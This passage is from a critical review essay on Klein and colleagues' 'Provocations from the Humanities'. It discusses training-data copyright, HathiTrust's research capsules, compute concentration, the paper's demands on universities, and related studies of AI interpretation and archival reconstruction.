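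On copyright, Klein and colleagues want artists to keep control of their work and be paid fairly, but they point out that letting writers and artists decide whether a model may train on it could also limit research. If a model omits most novels still in copyright, later scholars can't use it to study the culture that produced those novels. They prefer limited exceptions for research. David Bamman and colleagues, for example, built one of the largest digitised collections of copyrighted films by relying on fair use and on an exemption from the US law against breaking copy protection. That exemption must be renewed periodically, and the US Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing it again, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026).

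Fan fiction raises a different problem because its writers publish stories online where anyone can read them, but many expect only other fans to do so. Klein and colleagues cite research by Brianna Dym and Casey Fiesler, who found that members of these communities feared that wider circulation could reveal their sexuality or harm their careers. Copyright doesn't address this fear well, since the fear is more about exposure than copying. Asking for consent is also awkward when writers use pseudonyms to avoid being identified.

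The revised version adds the Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") licence, which Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote to protect its Māori-language recordings and other data. Under the licence, the broadcaster looks after the data for the people it came from, decides on access according to Māori custom, and expects any benefit to return to them. Copyright usually leaves permission to an individual owner, whereas this licence gives the decision to a community's guardians. It could have helped with a language archive better than with fan fiction, whose writers have no recognised body to represent them. The licence is hard to enforce because programs can copy web pages automatically without anyone asking for permission.

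The Research Center of HathiTrust, a non-profit digital library of about 19 million scanned books, offered scholars a technical compromise called "data capsules". These were secure virtual computers in which scholars could analyse copyrighted books and take away results without copying the books. Klein and colleagues praised this arrangement but doubted that it would last. HathiTrust (2024) had announced its plan to change the service four months before the paper's first version appeared.

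The doubt was justified, because the HathiTrust Research Center's *2026 HTRC Transition Guide* set 30 September 2026 as the last day of the capsules, and its *Announcements* said the centre would formally close at the end of the year. HathiTrust explained in its *HTRC Transition FAQ* that many member institutions had rarely used the service and that it wanted to spend the money on tools for more readers. At the time, the capsules were the only way to analyse HathiTrust's copyrighted books by computer.

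In August 2026, Northeastern University Library's *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* announced a five-year, $5 million replacement project with HathiTrust and Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to benefit the public. The partners plan to offer the books for non-commercial text analysis and for building specialised language models, which is close to what Klein and colleagues hoped for. Meanwhile, HathiTrust (2026) reported that the pirate site Anna's Archive was distributing a large part of HathiTrust's collection without permission. Scholars who obey the rules may therefore have worse access for a while than people willing to use pirated copies.

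### Compute, labour and control

The seventh provocation starts from Meredith Whittaker's argument that recent progress in AI owed more to concentrated data and computing power than to new ideas. Klein and colleagues conclude that universities and even governments struggle to take part, and individual scholars have no chance. They add that the cost of small improvements is growing exponentially, which harms the environment and leaves companies dependent on AI to stay solvent.

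The point about cost has some mathematical support. McKenzie and colleagues explain that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the compute used in training. Suppose the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute and the exponent is close to an early estimate by OpenAI researchers. Cutting the error by 5 per cent then takes about 2.8 times as much compute (0.95^(−20)). Ten such cuts reduce the error by about 40 per cent and take about 28,500 times as much compute. However, a small drop in prediction error can still make a model much more useful, and better training methods can change this relationship, so the calculation doesn't show that the gains are "minimal".

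Using a model is much cheaper than training one, and small models generally cost less to run than large ones. A scholar who can accept a weaker model can therefore afford to do a lot of work, even if the last small gains in performance remain expensive.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, narrow the gap further. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that these models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, so scholars without a large budget could study fairly recent models closely. Some open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen series, come from China, which counts against the paper's remark that five American chief executives make the decisions of global significance.

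People who download a model have no say in what went into it, and a company can stop releasing its models whenever it likes. Training a model remains difficult even at a small scale. Gonçalves and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model for 656 hours on eight specialised chips, which they could do because Nvidia, the chips' maker, gave them a grant. "Corporate capture" reasonably describes who controls training at the largest scale, but it is too strong a term for the use of models, which costs far less.

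The provocation also covers the people who produce the data. Klein and colleagues draw on Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's theory of data colonialism, which holds that companies separate data from these people and profit from it without paying them, much as colonial powers took land and resources. The comparison holds up better for control and profit than for dispossession, because a writer whose post is copied still has it, while a farmer driven off the land has lost the land. Still, the use of data can also cause losses, as when an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator.

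Klein and colleagues cite other scholars, including Paola Ricaurte, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, on the workers who clean and label data or remove disturbing material. Klein and colleagues see a parallel between companies' exploitation of this work and colonial labour. The paper doesn't give the evidence about wages, contracts and workers' freedom to leave that is needed to judge how close the parallel is. It also conflates the low pay of content moderators with universities' lack of affordable computing time to train models, although fixing one problem would not fix the other.

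The first version draws ways to resist from history, including the mutual aid networks of Black Americans in the nineteenth century, and from Indigenous ideas about the future of data. These could help workers organise or communities bargain over consent, but they are less useful to a humanities department that needs computer chips.

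## What the paper asks of institutions, and how it has been received

Klein and colleagues turn from companies to universities in their conclusion, "Against Humanities Extraction". They are glad that computer scientists have begun to draw on humanities scholarship, and that some Information Schools now hire people with humanities doctorates. But they fear that technical fields will take the expertise while the departments that produce it decline.

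### Borrowing and extraction

Klein and colleagues compare this danger to "elite capture", a term from research on foreign aid that describes powerful local people taking control of money intended for everyone. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò extended the term to politics and knowledge in his book *Elite Capture* (2022). In the paper's version, outsiders praise a group's contributions while taking control of the resources behind them. The outsiders then get the credit, and the original group can no longer decide what to work on next.

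Borrowing from a field is extraction only if the field loses money, posts or students. In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), which Klein and colleagues praise, Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru applied archivists' methods to collecting training data, and archivists still have those methods. An example of extraction would be a computer science group paying a historian for three years to advise on training data while her university closes its doctoral programme in history. The group would keep what it learned from her, but the university would no longer train historians who could succeed her.

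The paper doesn't show that the group's interest would have caused the closure. Humanities departments also lose money for other reasons, such as falling student numbers or cuts to government grants. One could test the causal claim by checking whether the humanities lost more posts at universities whose technical departments hired humanities scholars than at similar universities whose technical departments did not.

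Táíwò warns that when institutions defer to the members of a disadvantaged group who are already in the room, they may do nothing for the people who never got in. This is also awkward for the authors, several of whom are professors at wealthy universities such as Princeton, Emory and Johns Hopkins. Giving one of them a seat on an AI committee wouldn't help a lecturer on a one-year contract, or save a language department somewhere else. The paper's demand for funding addresses this problem better than its demand for seats.

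### The demands and how to check them

Klein and colleagues make six fairly concrete demands:

1. Humanities scholars should join a project at the start, instead of commenting on finished work. Grant applications and dated project plans would show who took part.
2. Technical researchers should credit them as co-authors. Author lists show this, and statements of who did what show it better.
3. Sponsored research and corporate grants should pay for humanities scholars' time, students and staff as they do for technical researchers'. Budgets would show this, though companies rarely publish them.
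4. New initiatives that claim to engage with history or culture should have humanities researchers among their leaders, and technical researchers should object if they don't. Most initiatives name their leaders publicly.
5. Anyone making claims about language, culture, history or the human record should cite at least one or two relevant experts. A reader can check the bibliography.
6. Institutions should stop treating "ethics", including work on "alignment" (getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions or values), as if it covered the humanities. Someone could count the fields of the people an AI ethics centre hires. Deborah Raji and colleagues did something similar when they examined which disciplines appeared in AI ethics syllabi.

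The citation demand is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to meet without changing the research. The citations that Sudharsan and colleagues examined suggest that researchers build on little of the outside work they cite, so one or two more references could easily have no effect on the work. Co-authorship has a similar weakness, since a team can add someone's name late in a project.

Klein and colleagues point out that humanities researchers teach more, earn less and have less administrative help than computer scientists, so unpaid collaboration is a greater burden for them. Comparing support per person would be fairer than comparing total funding, because chips cost more than visits to an archive. For example, if the computer scientist on a grant gets a term without teaching and two doctoral students, one could check whether the historian does too. Klein and colleagues also say that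 universities' own funding for humanities research is "several orders of magnitude" below that for technical research. Taken literally, this means a factor of about a thousand, which could be checked against university accounts.

Klein et al. also argue that experts in the humanities should have "similar input" to experts in optimisation, data management and chip programming, because AI now raises familiar problems of collating archives and interpreting culture. This is reasonable for a project that generates poems or summarises court records, but much less convincing for one that makes chips run faster. The paper's citation rule is more modest, since it applies only to researchers who make claims about culture or work on its products.

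### Publication

The revised version carries the heading of the 2026 FAccT conference in Montréal and is dated one day before the submission deadline. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full papers and accepted 325, or 33 per cent. Reviewers accepted 109 in the first round and asked for revisions to 304 others, 216 of which were later accepted.

It is unconfirmed whether the paper was among the 325. The heading shows only that the authors prepared the text for the conference, and they may not have submitted it. The proceedings should show whether the paper was included, because they list the title, authors and abstract even of papers presented at the conference but published elsewhere, according to FAccT's *Non-Archival Papers* (2026).

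The acceptance figures also don't show how humanities research in general fared. FAccT sorted the accepted papers into six areas, from evaluation (115 papers) to law and policy (30), and none corresponds to history, literature or culture.

### Interpretation at a machine learning conference

Two of the authors also took their case to a more technical audience, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities (2026) reported that its director, Meredith Martin, co-organised an ICML workshop in July 2026 on evaluating AI as a "cultural technology". It was one of 44 workshops chosen from 247 proposals, and ICML's first on the topic. Its selection suggests that the subject interests machine learning researchers, but doesn't show that they accept the provocations.

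In *On Models and Marbles*, a talk at the same year's conference, Klein argued that reasoning, the ability AI developers most often pursue, depends on interpretation, by which she means asking what a cultural object, such as a poem or a historical letter, really means. One of her examples is the "Blue Marble", the 1972 photograph of the whole Earth from space. A program might identify Africa in the picture and calculate the angle of the sunlight. People have also seen it as a picture of a fragile planet or a display of American power. Anyone who draws a political conclusion from the photograph has already chosen between such readings.

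The claim that reasoning depends on interpretation is too strong if it covers every step. A program that checks a formal proof applies rules to symbols regardless of what they mean. Interpretation is needed to decide what to prove and whether the symbols capture the original question. Klein goes further and calls interpretation "irreducibly human". In the poetry experiment by Zhi and colleagues, trained graders gave GPT-4o's readings higher marks than most participants' readings, so she would have to explain what the model's readings lacked.

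### Computational hermeneutics

*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate generative AI and takes a more favorable view of machines than "Provocations" does. Its nearly forty authors include two of Klein's co-authors, Maria Antoniak and Martin. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and its best-known idea is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses one line to understand a whole poem, then returns to the line with a better idea of the whole.

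Kommers and colleagues cite "Provocations from the Humanities" twice, once for the view that AI systems are cultural technologies and once for the view that culture is a place where people make and contest meaning. They object to treating culture as one more variable to measure. In their account, meaning depends on context, several interpretations can be valid at once, and interpretations often conflict. A test with a single correct answer will therefore miss much of what matters in a poem or a conversation.

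They offer three principles for benchmarks, which are easiest to see with Claude McKay's dialect poems:

- *Benchmarks should be iterative.* An evaluator could ask a model about one line, then about the whole poem, then supply Walter Jekyll's notes and return to the line, scoring how the reading changes.
- *They should include people.* The evaluator could study what readers and the model work out together, as well as what the model writes alone.
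- *They should measure cultural context.* An explanation that suits a student meeting Jamaican speech for the first time may be useless to a Jamaican poet, so the evaluator has to say whom the answer is for.

This approach gives developers more to work with than the provocation on culture, where Klein and colleagues mainly ask them to say which definition they are using. But a conversation with people takes longer to run than a list of questions, and two evaluators may get different results from the same model. Kommers and colleagues deny that any single set of tests could show which model is best at cultural work, but someone choosing a model for a museum still needs a comparison that another person can repeat. Kommers and colleagues point to existing benchmarks instead of building one, and one of their examples contrasts the norms of Chinese and American viewers. This equates culture with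 nationality, which Klein and colleagues object to.

The two papers also differ over who interprets. Kommers and colleagues hold that AI systems "do" interpretation, though not as humans do, and could do it better. They compare the hermeneutic circle to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to others in a text. The comparison is loose because, in the models behind most chatbots, each word's representation draws only on that word and the ones before it. The model therefore doesn't revise its representation of a poem's first line after reaching the last. It can still write a new comment on that line after processing the whole poem, which is closer to what a reader does.

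Martin and Antoniak could co-author both papers without contradicting themselves if "interpretation" means selecting a likely reading from context and "meaning" requires a person for whom the reading matters. Neither paper draws that distinction clearly.

### Filling gaps in the archive

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) tested a use of AI close to something the revised version warns against. They adapted Saidiya Hartman's critical fabulation and asked whether a language model's tendency to invent plausible details could help scholars reconstruct lives that archives barely record. *Critical Confabulation* appeared two months before the revised version and isn't a response to "Provocations from the Humanities". It cites earlier work by Klein and by Jessica Marie Johnson, but not that paper.

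The researchers needed people the models were unlikely to have learned about in training. They began with 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought from the early 1700s onwards, and searched for sentences from these documents in the public training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo-2 models. They discarded about a fifth of the documents because OLMo-2 had probably been trained on them, and set aside folktales and stories. From the rest, they picked people whose names were rare or absent in the training data, and had 156 after checking by hand.

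OpenAI's o3 model then turned the documents about each person into a timeline, typically of six one-sentence events. Three experts in African American studies checked 30 timelines and judged 98.3 per cent of the event summaries correct, but only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

Sui and colleagues tested models by hiding one event at a time. They gave the model the other events and the date range of the missing one, and asked it to write the missing sentence. In half the tests, they also gave it a hint about the type of event, such as a job or a relationship. A second program scored how closely the answer's story resembled the hidden event. An answer counted as correct if it scored above a threshold based on an undergraduate history student's judgements.

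OpenAI's GPT-5-chat scored highest, at 59.7 per cent, with the hint and a prompt designed to encourage creative discussion. This score somewhat overstates the model's ability because it is the best of 252 combinations of model, prompt and hint. With the basic prompt, GPT-5-chat scored 51.0 per cent without the hint and 55.5 per cent with it. The researchers also couldn't check whether GPT-5-chat's training data included the documents, though they could for OLMo-2.

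Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but the prompt could reverse the order. These are the percentages for OLMo-2, including one prompt adapted from research on "eccentric" prompts that a computer had written:

| Parameters | Basic prompt | Basic prompt with hint | "Eccentric" prompt with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.7 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| 7 billion | 33.8 | 38.5 | 58.8 |
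| 13 billion | 37.1 | 45.1 | 47.4 |
| 32 billion | 44.9 | 48.4 | 34.3 |

Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B reached 56.8 per cent with the same eccentric prompt and hint. These results fit the claim that bigger models are "not always" better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored anywhere from 20.2 to 58.8 per cent depending on the prompt and hint, which suggests that a scholar would have to test prompts on known events before trusting a small model.

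Models did best on roles such as jobs and titles (44.8 per cent on average) and worst on what people thought or believed (24.9 per cent). That is discouraging for historians of slavery, who may learn a person's occupation from a ledger but nothing about her opinions.

Klein and colleagues warn that people who try to make up for gaps in the archive "should not replace the real with the fabricated." Sui and colleagues would agree, since they want a model to propose several possibilities for a scholar to weigh against the evidence. They leave safeguards for tracking the source of each claim to future work. If the two groups disagree, it is over whether the proposals would still be labelled as proposals once they circulated beyond the scholar.

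The experiment can't settle this, because every hidden event had survived in a document. A real gap has no hidden sentence to check the answer against, and a wrong guess may read as well as a right one. Unrecorded events may also differ from recorded ones, much as people who left no letters differ from those who did. In "Venus in Two Acts" (2008), Hartman made restraint part of her method and refused to fill the gaps, whereas this test rewards a model for filling them.

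The project also does well on several of the institutional demands. Two of its four authors, Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So, are literary scholars. A humanities institute at the University of Chicago helped fund it, and it cites Hartman, Marisa Fuentes and Michel-Rolph Trouillot. Bringing humanities scholars into AI research evidently doesn't guarantee caution about invented history.

### Citations and disagreement

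In *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, Karjus (2026) cites "Provocations from the Humanities" once, alongside two other works, to support the point that openness is a matter of degree. He lists it as a 2025 preprint, but that doesn't settle the FAccT question, because scholars often keep citing the version they first read.

Despite the citation, Karjus differs from the paper on other points. He thinks that language models let scholars measure more cultural material but leave the basic logic of research mostly unchanged. He also describes AI agents that write code, analyse data and draft papers, and expects small teams to do work that once needed several kinds of specialist. This could weaken the case for the partnerships that Klein and colleagues want. A historian with a capable agent may no longer need a computer scientist, and a computer scientist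 may ask a model about McKay instead of consulting a literary scholar. Karjus warns that somebody still has to know enough to reject a plausible but poorly grounded result, and that delegating tasks to machines may remove the paid work through which students acquire that knowledge.

Nobody appears to have published a direct critique of "Provocations from the Humanities", but neither that nor the citations show agreement with it, especially since Kommers and colleagues were partly citing their own work.

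Other humanities scholars have made related arguments. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (University of California Press, 2026), the literary scholar Lauren Goodlad argues that literary and cultural criticism can contribute much to the understanding of generative AI. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender urges humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and scholarship, whereas several of the projects that Klein and colleagues praise train or customise language models. Bender also urges them to resist the "logic of domains", the habit of treating other fields as places to apply computer science's general methods. Klein and colleagues use that vocabulary when they advise AI researchers to involve "domain experts".

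*The case for humanities based studies of AI production and effect* (2026) likewise finds that generative AI sharpens old oppositions within the humanities. These divisions complicate the demand for leadership seats, because a committee with one place for the humanities would get very different advice from Bender than from Klein.
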